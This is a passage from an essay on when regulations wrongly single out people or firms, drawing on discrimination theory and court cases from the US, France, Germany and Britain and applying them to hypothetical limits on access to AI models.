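Suppose the law requires AI companies to screen their users, and the approved software bars everyone with a certain keyboard layout because several attackers in an old sample used it. If that was a coincidence, the ban protects nobody. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) warns against proxies with no intuitive connection to what they are meant to predict, especially if the people who use them have no incentive to look for a causal link. Automated screening can find thousands of such proxies, and most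 of the people excluded will never learn which one was used.

A rule based on an irrelevant trait isn't always wrongful. In a weekly lottery that decides who loses hours, a person's ticket number is unrelated to how dangerous she is, but the lottery singles nobody out if everyone is equally dangerous and the draw is fair. A relevant trait can also be a bad reason to treat people differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restaurant owner whose racist customers would leave if he hired people of a certain race. Turning those applicants away is wrong even though their race is relevant to his profits. Similarly, a government might calm public fear of AI by barring an unpopular minority from using it, but this could work only because the public is prejudiced.

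Some philosophers look instead at whether people can change the trait. This explains why race is a suspect ground but not why religion is, since people can leave a religion. Age is also a problem for this test, because nobody can change their age, yet most people do not see 17-year-olds as a wronged group. This is probably because an age limit burdens almost everyone for the same few years of life.

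### Exempting people who pose the same danger

In the 1940s New York City banned advertising vehicles from its streets because they distracted drivers and pedestrians, but let businesses advertise their own goods on their delivery trucks. The Railway Express Agency ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold advertising space on them, including to Camel cigarettes. After a magistrate fined the company, it objected that a cigarette dealer could legally display the same poster on its own truck. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Railway Express Agency, Inc. et al. v. New York* (1949). Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that the authorities might have concluded that businesses advertising their own goods caused less distraction, and that a city need not remove every distraction at once.

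Justice Robert Jackson was less easily satisfied. He saw "not even a pretense" that the forbidden posters were more dangerous than the permitted ones, and thought a law should treat groups differently only if the difference between them relates to the law's purpose. He still voted for the city because he thought causing a danger for pay was different enough from causing it in one's own business.

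Jackson's standard would rule out a regulation that bars foreign biology students from a model that could help design a pathogen but admits citizens with the same training and just as little vetting. Even if the foreign students are dangerous enough to justify keeping them out, they can object that equally dangerous citizens keep their access. The American chip rule of November 2026 is harder to judge because its exemption for American-owned data centres depends on reports to the US government. If those reports make chips less likely to be diverted, an American-owned data centre poses less danger than a neighbouring Malaysian one.

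A government can answer the complaint that a rule singles people out by extending the restriction to everyone who is equally dangerous. Jackson counted this as an advantage, because the government can still regulate the danger more broadly after a court strikes down an unequal rule. This isn't levelling down, since restricting each additional dangerous person makes the public safer.

A regulator with enough staff to inspect only ten large computing clusters this year will leave out an eleventh, even if it is just as risky, and the owners of the ten have little to complain about. But they have a serious complaint if the regulator passed over the eleventh because its owner has friends in the ministry, or if the regulator inspects the same ten again next year.

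### Demeaning people, or ignoring them as individuals

A school district does teenagers no wrong by seating them at the back of the bus, but cities in the segregated American South wronged Black passengers by seating them there. *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (Hellman, 2014) explains the difference by what each policy expresses. In her view, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means that it expresses that they are less worthy of concern or respect and comes from someone with the power to put them down. Teenagers are not a group to whom society denies all sorts of rights, so their seating plan carries no such message. People's feelings about a policy don't settle whether it demeans them. Hellman holds that Montgomery demeaned Rosa Parks even though she refused to give in to humiliation.

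On this account, a state would wrong members of an ethnic minority if it let them use frontier models only with a police officer watching, even if this took none of their time. Accurate statistics would not excuse it. *On Racial Profiling* reports Hellman's argument that profiling Black people as likely criminals suggests that they are disposed to crime by nature, a claim that goes far beyond any difference in crime rates.

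Hellman's account has trouble with odd traits that nobody has ever despised. Times Higher Education's review of her book, *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, imagines an admissions officer who rejects David and Denise because of the first letter of their names. There is no history of contempt for names beginning with D, so Hellman would not call the decision demeaning, but it still seems to wrong David and Denise. The keyboard rule has the same feature. Critics also doubt that a message can be wrong by itself. If a tourist uses a slur without knowing what it means and hurts nobody, it is hard to say what he did wrong.

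Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when the way people decide shows disrespect for others as persons, who are one another's equals and run their own lives. Respecting people as equals means giving everyone's interests the same weight unless there is a reason not to. An official drafting a chip rule fails to do this if they never consider how it will burden Malaysian hospitals because those hospitals are Malaysian. The David and Denise case is also easier for Eidelson, because the admissions officer may be ignoring better evidence about both of them.

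In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) thinks that when we ask to be treated as individuals, we are asking for respect as people who run our own lives. Such respect does not rule out generalising about people. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* attributes the failure to treat someone as an individual to relying too much on statistics when better evidence about the person is reasonably available, and even then the duty to use that evidence has limits. A ministry would fail in this way if it barred a researcher from a frontier model because of her nationality without reading the ten years of her safety records in its own files.

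People often accept treatment that ignores them as individuals. A careful 15-year-old can't get a driving licence, and no official checks how well she would drive. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that several philosophers therefore deny that failing to treat people as individuals is the core of wrongful discrimination, since only generalisations about certain groups seem to trouble us.

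### Rules their makers would not accept for themselves

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a law must come from all and apply to all. It may create privileges but may not name the people who get them. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), allowed laws to treat groups differently if people both inside and outside the group can see the justification. The best-known test for this comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Rawls designed it for a society's basic institutions, but one can similarly ask whether the people writing a single rule would accept it without knowing which group they belonged to.

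Jackson had a more practical reason to want general laws. Officials who can choose to burden only a few people escape the political punishment that a larger number would inflict. A ban on all vehicle advertising in New York would have hit the big newspapers, which also advertised on trucks, so the city would have needed a much better case for it. This safeguard is missing when the burden falls on foreigners, who can't vote against the officials responsible.

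A legislature might cap the compute of every start-up but exempt the three large companies that employ many of its voters. A legislator who might turn out to be the founder of a start-up would want evidence that the large companies are safer. If nobody can produce any, the cap fails the test.

A rule can be worded generally and still target one party. A licence requirement for "any city-state within 200 kilometres of the equator with more than five million inhabitants" names no country but applies only to Singapore. A rule can also name someone without wronging him, as when a court bars a convicted hacker from using certain models. People behind the veil would also accept some bad rules. If a ban hits only one person in 10,000, someone who doesn't know her own position may accept the gamble, just as a list of victims can seem acceptable while it is sealed. Rawls thought that people behind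 the veil should focus on the worst position they might end up in, which removes this problem but would also rule out many sensible risks. The result also depends on who is behind the veil, because if only citizens are, they can safely accept any burden on foreigners.

### Burden after burden

Some governments let only people with a security clearance work with certain technologies. Suppose a state applied such a rule to frontier models after decades of refusing clearances to members of one minority out of prejudice. The rule doesn't mention the minority, and a clearance may be a good sign that someone is trustworthy. Yet the people who lose access are largely those the state has already wronged. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". In her view, it is a different wrong from demeaning people, and anyone who bases a new decision on the old injustice becomes implicated in that injustice.

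Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is bad because of the harm it does, and he gives more weight to harm to people who are already badly off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, this harm builds up through many acts that each contribute a little. Critics object that one employer's contribution may be too small to make a difference, and that individuals may not be responsible for correcting patterns across a whole society. Neither objection does much to excuse a government, because it makes rules for everyone at once and is responsible for such patterns if anyone is.

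Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination fails to treat people as equals in three ways. It can keep a group socially below others, with less power and a worse reputation. It can deny people a "basic good", meaning something they need to be full members of society and to be seen as such. It can also take away a freedom that *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* describes, the freedom to decide how to live without constantly having to treat one of your own traits as a disadvantage. An immigrant who avoids a career in chemistry because she expects her nationality to block her access to every good AI model has lost some of that freedom, even if no official ever turns her down. If AI models become as necessary for work and public services as some writers expect, access to them may become a basic good.

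Moreau also argues that a facially neutral rule can be wrong because of negligence. If an agency requires face scans for access but never checks whether they work equally well for everyone, it treats some people's interests as less important than its own convenience. In *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, Sangiovanni objects that Moreau never explains when and why it is wrong for one group to rank below another, and that deliberative freedom adds no separate ground for complaint.

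Counting a group's burdens is not enough to tell whether a rule singles it out. The few largest AI developers face reporting duties, audits and licence conditions year after year because they train the most powerful models, but this has not put them at the bottom of society. A group with no history of burdens can also be wronged. If a government barred all Norwegians from frontier models for no reason, it would wrong them, even though Norwegians are among the richest people in the world.

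### A proxy compared with a check

An example with invented figures shows how much can depend on the alternatives to a proxy. Two groups have 1,000,000 users each. The first includes 20 people who would use the model for an attack, and the second includes 10. The government can bar the whole first group or check users one by one. The check stops 80 per cent of attackers and wrongly bars 1 per cent of harmless users.

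| Rule | Attackers stopped, out of 30 | Harmless people cut off | Harmless people cut off per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the first group | 20 | 999,980 | about 50,000 |
| Check everyone | 24 | about 20,000 | 833 |
| Check only the first group | 16 | about 10,000 | 625 |

The proxy is accurate in that members of the first group are twice as likely to be attackers. But their risk is still tiny, so barring the group shuts out about 50,000 harmless people for every attacker. Checking everyone instead stops four more attackers and cuts off about a fiftieth as many harmless people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues, 2022) discusses the philosopher Clinton Castro's suggestion that we fail to respect someone's individuality if we expose her to a risk of misclassification that she could reasonably reject. A harmless member of the first group is certain to lose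 access under the ban, but faces only a 1 per cent risk under the general check, the same as everyone else. She can therefore reasonably reject the ban as long as the check is available.

Profiling could return in a milder form. Checking only the first group cuts off 625 harmless people for each attacker stopped. Extending the check to the second group stops eight more attackers but cuts off 1,250 harmless people for each of them. A government with little money would be tempted to check only the first group. Whether it may do so depends less on these numbers than on what the check involves and what other burdens the first group bears.

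The ban could be the better choice if the check caught only 15 of the 30 attackers and every attack might kill a million people. The ban would then stop five more attackers than the check, but it would cut off about 196,000 additional harmless people for each. The check would still cut off fewer harmless people per attacker stopped unless it were nearly useless. A check that catches 80 per cent of attackers does worse than the ban on this measure only if it wrongly bars more than 60 per cent of harmless users.

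The check could also be too much of a burden, since all 2,000,000 users have to go through it. Leaving the attackers aside, the ban does less total harm if being checked harms each person at least about half as much as losing access would. Showing a passport does far less harm than that, but waiting six months or handing over medical records and private messages might do that much.

A much larger gap in risk can also make the ban compare better with the general check, but only if the dangerous group is small. If the first group contained more attackers, the check would catch more of them too. But if the 20 attackers belong to a group of 10,000, and the other 1,990,000 users include the remaining ten, barring the small group cuts off 499 harmless people per attacker stopped, compared with 833 for a general check. Members of the small group are then about 400 times as likely to be attackers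 as other users, instead of twice as likely. Even then, checking only the small group would cut off far fewer harmless people than barring it.

### The case for proxies

Frederick Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends generalising about groups. One of its examples is laws against owning pit bull terriers. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, pit bulls caused 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites in the United States between 1983 and 1987, although only 1 per cent of American dogs were pit bulls. Per dog, that is about 250 times the rate for other breeds. Most pit bulls never hurt anyone, but it would be strange to say that the state must assess each dog individually.

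Schauer is right that proxies are unavoidable. Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek argued in the 1940s that every law sorts people into classes, so a ban on all unequal treatment would be a ban on legislation, as *Equal Protection of the Laws* recounts. Even the individual check in the example uses a proxy, because it looks at a user's documents or behaviour and infers what she will do from what similar people have done. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, defines statistical profiling similarly, as estimating what individuals will do from the groups they can be assigned to. The choice is therefore between better and worse proxies, and better ones usually cost more.

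Individual assessment can also be too slow. If a newly released model turns out to help people build weapons, vetting two million users may take months, and a crude ban may be the only protection available this week. That is a good argument for a ban that expires soon. Individual assessment can also be more intrusive than a proxy. Anyone can look up where a company has its headquarters, but finding out whether its managers are loyal to a hostile army means investigating their contacts, finances and opinions. Such an investigation may be impossible for foreign customers, because the only authority that holds the records is the government one is worried about. Individual judgements are not always fairer either, because an official who decides case by case has more room for prejudice and bribes than one who applies a fixed rule.

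This is a strong defence against the claim that generalising wrongs people in itself, but it doesn't show that every accurate generalisation is acceptable. Times Higher Education's *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it* (2005), a review of Schauer's book, puts two of its questions side by side: whether other countries may keep all English people out of football matches because English fans are more often violent, and whether the police may stop and search young Black men because more of them carry illegal drugs. Even if the statistics were equally good in both cases, many people would still find the searches much worse, and Hellman and Moreau can explain why. An English fan misses a match and goes home to a country where nobody thinks less of him for being English, while a young Black man meets the same suspicion from employers, landlords and shopkeepers.

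### Where the criteria agree and where they part

Hardly anyone would say that the weekly lottery singles people out, even though it does badly on the criteria about aims, traits and exemptions. It deliberately takes hours from 50 people for a public purpose, picks them by a number unrelated to risk, and spares others who are just as dangerous. But it demeans nobody, its makers could accept it without knowing their own numbers, and it doesn't keep picking the same people. So a rule can fail three of the criteria without wronging anyone, at least if the people it covers are alike.

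The security clearance rule shows the opposite pattern. It isn't meant to target anyone, the trait it uses tracks the risk, and it exempts no one without a clearance. Someone behind a veil of ignorance might well accept it. The problem is visible only in the history of the clearances, so a court or agency that looked at the rule alone would miss it.

The criteria differ most on an accurate proxy for nationality, such as the first group in the numerical example. Those who ask only whether the trait tracks the risk have no objection. Jackson would ask about the ten attackers in the second group, who keep their access. Eidelson's answer depends largely on whether the government could have used the check. Hellman's depends on how people in that country regard the nationality, however accurate the statistics are.

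These cases differ in whether the losers have a good reason to accept the result, which Spiekermann thinks they need. A juror has one, because everyone serves in turn. The minority without clearances can't be given a reason of this kind, because the state caused the lack of clearance that it now holds against them. A harmless member of the first group might be told that her compatriots are twice as likely to attack, and that there was no workable way to tell her apart from them. If the check exists, the second part is false, and a risk of one in 50,000 is a weak reason by itself.

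## How courts separate shared burdens from special sacrifices

Someone who loses access to a technology because of her nationality or line of business can take her complaint to court, where judges have to decide it. They can let the government impose the burden but make it compensate the people who bear it, or they can forbid the burden regardless of payment. None of the leading cases is about AI, but in most of them a government defended a rule on grounds of safety or the public good.

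### Paying the few for what everyone gains

The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation agreed to build 11 boats for the US Navy but defaulted. The government took ten unfinished hulls and their materials and moved everything to naval shipyards in other states. Rice had not paid its suppliers, who held liens under Maine law that let them seek payment from the value of the boats. Nobody can enforce a lien against the federal government, so the transfer made the liens worthless. In *Armstrong et al. v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Hugo Black, that the government owed the suppliers whatever their liens had been worth.

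The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Black explained that its purpose is to stop the government from forcing "some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole ought to bear. He thought it didn't matter whether anyone had meant to destroy the liens, because the suppliers had lost valuable property and the government had gained by it. Three dissenting justices replied that the government had merely acquired some boats and does not owe compensation every time a lawful act makes somebody's property worthless.

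Black's sentence states the aim of compensation but not which burdens the public ought to bear, and in 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that it had never found a "set formula" for deciding this. That case, *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City*, arose when the city's landmarks commission refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal in Manhattan build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of the station. The decision lists the factors that still govern such disputes: how much the restriction costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner had invested, and what kind of action the government took. Occupying property is more likely to require compensation than a programme that adjusts benefits and burdens for the common good. The company lost because it could keep running the station as it had for 65 years, earn a reasonable return, and transfer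 its unused building rights to at least eight nearby plots.

Penn Central also argued that the city had singled it out, because a zoning law restricts every property in a district while a landmarks law picks individual buildings. Justice William Brennan answered for the majority that the city was following a comprehensive plan, under which it had designated more than 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, noted that New York had over a million buildings, so the city had picked roughly one in 2,500. An owner in a zoned district benefits because the neighbours have to observe the same limits, but the owner of a landmark gets little except the honour. The plan is good evidence that the city did not choose Penn Central out of malice, but it doesn't explain why the owner should pay for a view that all New Yorkers enjoy, and Rehnquist has the stronger argument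 on that point.

Lunney (1992), in *A Critical Reexamination of the Takings Jurisprudence*, concludes that the Court's factors do not achieve what Black said compensation was for. Some older judgments went further. In a 1907 case, a jury had charged two landowners in Washington $558 and $475 for improving the alley next to their lots, which had been worth only $368 and $300. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it very unlikely that a wider alley had nearly trebled their value, and the Court limited each owner's share to what he gained. Lunney wants courts to ask whether the government has damaged the property of very few people to benefit very many, because he distrusts legislatures when a small, organised group and a large, scattered one compete over property. His proposal fits Penn Central well but would be awkward for safety rules. If only five companies can train a model capable of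 causing a catastrophe, any limit on such training burdens very few to benefit very many, so the public would have to compensate those companies for not endangering it.

Under the present tests, American owners usually lose when a restriction prevents harm or serves an urgent public need. Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple trees, and paid nothing for the value of the standing trees. A brickyard owner in Los Angeles lost 87.5 per cent of his property's value when the city banned brickmaking in his district. The Court also refused compensation when the federal government closed gold mines to free skilled miners for other mining work.

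Temporary bans are even less likely to lead to compensation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, planners around Lake Tahoe halted building from 1981 to 1984 while they prepared a new land-use plan. In 2002, the Court declined to treat such a ban as an automatic taking, even if it temporarily forbids all economic use. American courts would probably treat a moratorium on training large AI models the same way. In a 2005 case about petrol station rents, the Court said that takings law concerns the burden a regulation imposes, not whether the regulation works, so a developer who wants to argue that a limit makes nobody safer needs a different kind of claim.

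The form of a restriction can matter more than the size of the loss. Justia's *Just Compensation*, an annotated guide to the clause, describes a 2015 case about raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop to keep prices stable. The government owed them full market value because it physically took the raisins. By the same logic, a government that confiscated a company's chips would owe the company their market value. If it only forbade the company to run them, a court would apply the Penn Central factors, even though the company might lose just as much.

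Many people burdened by AI restrictions could not bring such a claim. Foreigners can rely on the clause only if they have entered American territory and developed substantial connections with the country, which excludes most Malaysian chip buyers. Justia also notes that, in general, nobody has a property right in a rule of law staying the same, and that owners usually have to bear indirect losses. When the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, a customer who lost a contract because of it got no compensation. A laboratory whose AI supplier has to stop serving it is in much the same position.

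### Equality before public burdens in France and Germany

French law is more generous in principle. A 1934 law protected dairy farmers by banning cream substitutes that were not made entirely from milk. La Fleurette had to stop making Gradine, a mixture of milk, peanut oil and egg yolk that nobody had shown to be unhealthy. In 1938 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the state to compensate the company, although the state had done nothing unlawful and the law did not mention compensation. The judges found no sign that parliament had meant La Fleurette to bear the burden alone, and held that the community should bear it because parliament had created it in the general interest.

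This principle, equality before public burdens, goes back to the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, under which citizens share the costs of government according to their means. It covers only losses that are both serious and special, meaning that they fall on a few people. Parliament can also rule out compensation. French courts long inferred from a law's purpose that parliament had done so, but in 2003, in a case about fish farmers who had lost stock to protected cormorants, the Conseil d'État held that a law does not rule out compensation merely by failing to mention it. La Fleurette had a stronger claim because Gradine was harmless. A company whose model could help people build weapons would have a weaker claim than one whose harmless product falls under a compute cap only because the cap is broad.

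German lawyers call a loss a special sacrifice when the state imposes it on a few people for the public good and it exceeds what the state expects everyone to bear. The idea comes from a Prussian code of 1794. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to injuries from compulsory smallpox vaccination. Everyone had to accept the vaccination and its small risk, but people who suffered serious harm had sacrificed more than the rest, so the state owed them compensation. In the moral debate this is an ex post view, because people who turn out to lose still have a claim even if everyone faced the same risk beforehand.

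A rule can impose a special sacrifice on some people without naming them. The state of Hesse required publishers to give a library one free copy of everything they printed, which costs the publisher of a popular paperback very little. In 1981 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state could not require this of publishers of expensive books in tiny editions without compensating them. AI rules can also burden firms unequally. A compulsory audit that costs €200,000 is a minor expense for the largest developer but may bankrupt a start-up. The German approach would be to keep the audit and help the firms that could not otherwise survive it.

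The nearest precedent for restricting a whole technology is Germany's exit from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament set closing dates for every reactor, only months after it had extended their lives. The Constitutional Court decided in 2016 that parliament could do this even without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous, because it was free to reassess a risk it had previously accepted. But the state owed compensation for investments that operators had made in reliance on the extension, and for electricity quotas that two of them could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. The companies bore the ordinary risk that the public would turn against their technology, while the state paid for expectations it had encouraged. The same approach would be sensible for AI data centres that a government first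 encourages and soon afterwards restricts.

### Intent and effect

Compensation does little for people who object to how a rule treats their group. Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts and repeatedly applied for better state jobs. The state ranked every veteran who passed an examination above every non-veteran, whatever their marks, and veterans kept this preference for life. In 1971 she got the second-highest mark for one post but came sixth on the list, behind five male veterans. Over 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, mainly because the United States had never drafted women, and partly because the armed forces had limited how many women could enlist.

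Feeney lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1979. The majority in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* held that a facially neutral law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if the legislature chose it at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its harm to a group. The legislators knew that most veterans were men. The majority accepted that such an inevitable effect can support a strong inference of intent, but thought that this law's history pointed the other way because it had always covered women who served. Justice John Paul Stevens added that the veterans' preference disadvantaged 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women. Men were therefore about 39 per cent of the people it disadvantaged.

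Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He thought that when the foreseeable effect is so lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice, particularly since only four states had a preference this broad and others used only extra points or tie-breaks. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) argues that the decision made the intent standard "virtually useless" as a test of race and sex discrimination. Legislators rarely say on record that they want to harm anyone, and can nearly always name another purpose. The argument for requiring intent is that almost every tax, licence and examination affects some groups more than others, so a court that struck down laws for their effects alone would have to supervise most legislation.

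A statute can set a stricter standard than the Constitution. At a power station in North Carolina, the Duke Power Company had openly kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect and made that illegal, the company began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high-school diploma, for the better jobs. In the state, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act forbids such requirements, whatever the employer's motives, unless they relate to the ability to do the job. Feeney couldn't rely on the Act because it exempts preferences for veterans.

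European law also looks at effects, and holds governments to the same standard. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered schools in Ostrava, where a Roma child was 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to be placed in a special school for pupils with learning disabilities. The placement tests did not mention ethnicity, and the court did not require proof that anyone had intended to segregate the children. The figures were enough to shift the burden of proof to the Czech government, which failed to give an objective reason for the difference.

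An age check that locks out adults of one ethnic group twice as often as other adults would probably pass the test in *Feeney*, unless someone could show that legislators wanted that result. Under European law, the state would have to explain why it had not used a more accurate check. The European approach is better suited to automated systems, which can treat groups very differently without anyone intending it.

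### Laws that name their target

American courts have rarely enforced Justice Jackson's principle that officials should have to impose on everyone what they impose on a few. The majority in *Feeney* cited the 1949 advertising case where he stated it for a much weaker rule, that a court only checks the basic validity of a classification. A business that challenges a rival's exemption will usually lose if the legislature could have had a rational ground for it.

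The Constitution's one firm ban on targeting forbids Congress and the states to pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court used this ban to strike down a law that stopped the salaries of three named federal employees whom members of Congress considered subversive. But a law can name someone without being a bill of attainder. In 1977 the Court upheld a law that gave the government custody of President Richard Nixon's papers and tapes after he resigned, calling him "a legitimate class of one" because only his records were in immediate danger of destruction. To decide whether a law punishes, judges ask whether it resembles a traditional punishment, whether it plausibly serves some other purpose, and whether the record shows that legislators wanted to punish. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on Kaspersky antivirus software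 in federal agencies, reasoning that the ban protected government computers against Russian intrusion.

TikTok raised similar arguments against a law Congress passed in April 2024, which gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell it or have it removed from American app stores. The law named both companies, but it covers other apps controlled by a foreign adversary only after the president makes a finding, gives public notice and reports to Congress. TikTok complained that Congress had denied it this procedure. The appeals court in Washington rejected its claims in December 2024, including the claim that the law was a bill of attainder. The court reasoned that a forced sale was not a punishment, because it aimed to prevent future harm and TikTok could continue under a new owner.

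In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. It ruled only on freedom of speech and stressed that its ruling was narrow. The Court accepted that Congress had treated TikTok differently from other apps that collect personal data, but found that a foreign adversary's control over an app with 170 million American users justified the difference. A government can therefore name a company in a law if it can point to a danger that sets the company apart. Jackson would have pressed the question of whether other apps were just as dangerous, but the judges largely left that to Congress.

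### Foreign suspects in Belmarsh prison

British judges did press this point, in a case about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to deport foreigners it suspected of terrorism, but European human rights law barred it from sending anyone to a country where they would face torture. A new law therefore let the Home Secretary detain such people indefinitely without charge. They could leave at any time for a country willing to take them, and two did. Most of the others were held in Belmarsh prison in London. The Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention* reports that nine people brought the case and that most had been detained for almost three years when the judgment came in December 2004.

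The result depended on whom the court compared the detainees with. The government compared them with foreign suspects whom it could deport and so did not need to imprison. The detainees compared themselves with British suspects, whom the government also could not deport but had left free. In the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Bingham asked whether two people's circumstances are so similar that a fair-minded person would want a positive reason for treating one of them worse. In immigration law the answer would have been no, because citizens have a right to live in the country. But the government was using immigration law to deal with a security problem, and the threat from a suspect did not depend on his nationality. According to intelligence estimates, over a thousand people from the UK had attended training camps in Afghanistan in five years. An official review found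 that nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities for suspected involvement in international terrorism were British.

The Court of Appeal had thought it would be surprising if equality law stopped a minister from detaining a smaller group instead of a larger one. Lord Bingham answered that affecting fewer people cannot be a defence, because every discriminatory measure affects fewer people than a general one would. The government had to justify the difference in treatment. At least for fundamental rights, his answer rules out the argument from totals that favoured taking 12 hours a week from the same 50 people.

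The government had also weakened its own case by writing in a policy paper that detaining British citizens would be "a very grave step" and difficult to justify. Lord Nicholls replied that indefinite detention is no more draconian for a citizen than for a foreigner who cannot leave for fear of torture. If milder measures were enough for British suspects, he could not see why foreigners had to be in prison. One detainee was already out on bail, required to wear an electronic tag, stay at home, ring a security company five times a day, and go without a computer or mobile phone. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not work for the others. Eight of the nine judges ruled against the government. The same comparison between foreigners and equally dangerous citizens can be applied to the American order of June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from two AI models.

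Parliament let the detention power lapse in March 2005 and replaced it with control orders, which could apply to any terrorism suspect, British or foreign. A control order could force someone to wear a tag, stay at home for most of the day and avoid certain people, again without a criminal trial. Ministers had imposed control orders on 52 people, including British citizens, by the time Parliament replaced the system at the end of 2011.

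This was clearly an improvement for the foreign suspects, since even a harsh curfew is better than indefinite imprisonment. British suspects were worse off than before, but the public may have gained some safety, because the old law had not covered them. So the change was not levelling down. It also fits Jackson's prediction fairly well. The government had used a power against foreigners that it was unwilling to use against its own voters, and when it had to write one rule for everybody, it chose a milder one.

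Lord Hoffmann warned in the Belmarsh judgment that extending detention to citizens would cure nothing, because such a power in any form was incompatible with the British constitution. Control orders exposed the whole population, rather than a small group of foreigners, to restrictions without trial, and their equal wording made them easier to defend. But in 2007 the House of Lords found that curfews of 18 hours a day amounted to detention. The burden also remained uneven, because ministers used the orders almost entirely against men they suspected of Islamist terrorism. On balance the new law was fairer than the old one, but mainly because it was milder. If Parliament had instead extended indefinite detention to citizens, it would have met the objection about foreigners while treating more people badly.

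### The four limbs of proportionality

Lord Bingham also found the detentions disproportionate. Proportionality requires a restriction to serve an important aim, help achieve it, go no further than necessary and strike a fair balance. His version had the first three parts, or limbs, and later British judgments made the fourth explicit. The table applies all four to the Belmarsh detentions and to the hypothetical ban discussed earlier, on a group of a million users, 20 of them attackers.

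| Limb | Belmarsh detentions | Ban on the first group of users |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough to limit a right? | Yes, protection against terrorist attacks | Yes, if the attacks would be serious |
| Does the restriction help achieve the aim? | Poorly, since British suspects stayed free and foreign ones could leave for France | Yes, it stops 20 of the 30 attackers |
| Would a less intrusive measure do? | Yes, tags and curfews | Yes, a check of all users stops 24 attackers and bars far fewer harmless people |
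| Is the gain worth the loss to those affected? | Doubtful, since some detainees may have meant Britain no harm | Depends on how much damage 20 attackers would do |

The third limb largely decides both cases, because the government had a better alternative each time. The fourth limb comes closest to the way moral theories weigh complaints against benefits. Under it, a court can reject even the mildest effective restriction if the danger is small and the loss is great.

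Proportionality can also protect a company. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it might help to finance nuclear weapons. The UK Supreme Court struck down the order in 2013 by five votes to four. Lord Sumption saw no good reason to single out this bank, because customers of any Iranian bank with international business could use its ordinary services for the weapons programme. Lord Reed, whose four-part version of the test British courts now use, applied it to the same facts and dissented. He thought the Treasury had to judge how much good restricting one bank would do. Judges can therefore agree on the test and still disagree about how far to defer to the government's reasoning.

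### Where judges defer

Judges defer most on whether a danger exists. Britain was the only one of 45 countries in the Council of Europe that had suspended the right to liberty because of terrorism, and a parliamentary committee had repeatedly doubted that the evidence justified it. Lord Bingham accepted the government's assessment anyway, though with misgivings. He reasoned that the government had to predict what people around the world might do, and that a prediction isn't unreasonable just because it fails to come true. A court that followed him would probably accept almost any credible official warning about a catastrophe from AI. But Bingham refused to defer as much on who should bear the burden.

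This division of work is sensible, but the two questions cannot be fully separated. Whether a foreign user and a citizen are in a similar position depends on how dangerous each of them is, and often only the government has that information. The Belmarsh detainees were helped by a specialist tribunal's undisputed finding that British suspects posed a threat too. If the evidence about dangerous AI users stays secret, people who lose access may be unable to show that others who are just as dangerous have kept it.

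The right at stake matters as well. The European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other rights it protects, and the judges looked so closely at the Belmarsh detentions because personal liberty is among the most important of these. A researcher who cannot use a frontier model might first have to show that the restriction affects a protected right, such as freedom of expression. Even winning may not bring quick relief, because under British law a declaration that a statute violates human rights leaves the statute in force until Parliament or a minister changes it. Most of the Belmarsh detainees were not released until March 2005.

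A burden can pass all these tests and still be unfair. The majority in *Feeney* conceded that the veterans' preference might be unwise and that many people thought it unfair, but held that the Constitution does not protect anyone from ill-advised laws. The owners of the closed gold mines lost their business for the sake of the whole country, and the courts awarded them no compensation, though Congress could still have paid them.

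## The dispute over locking down only the old

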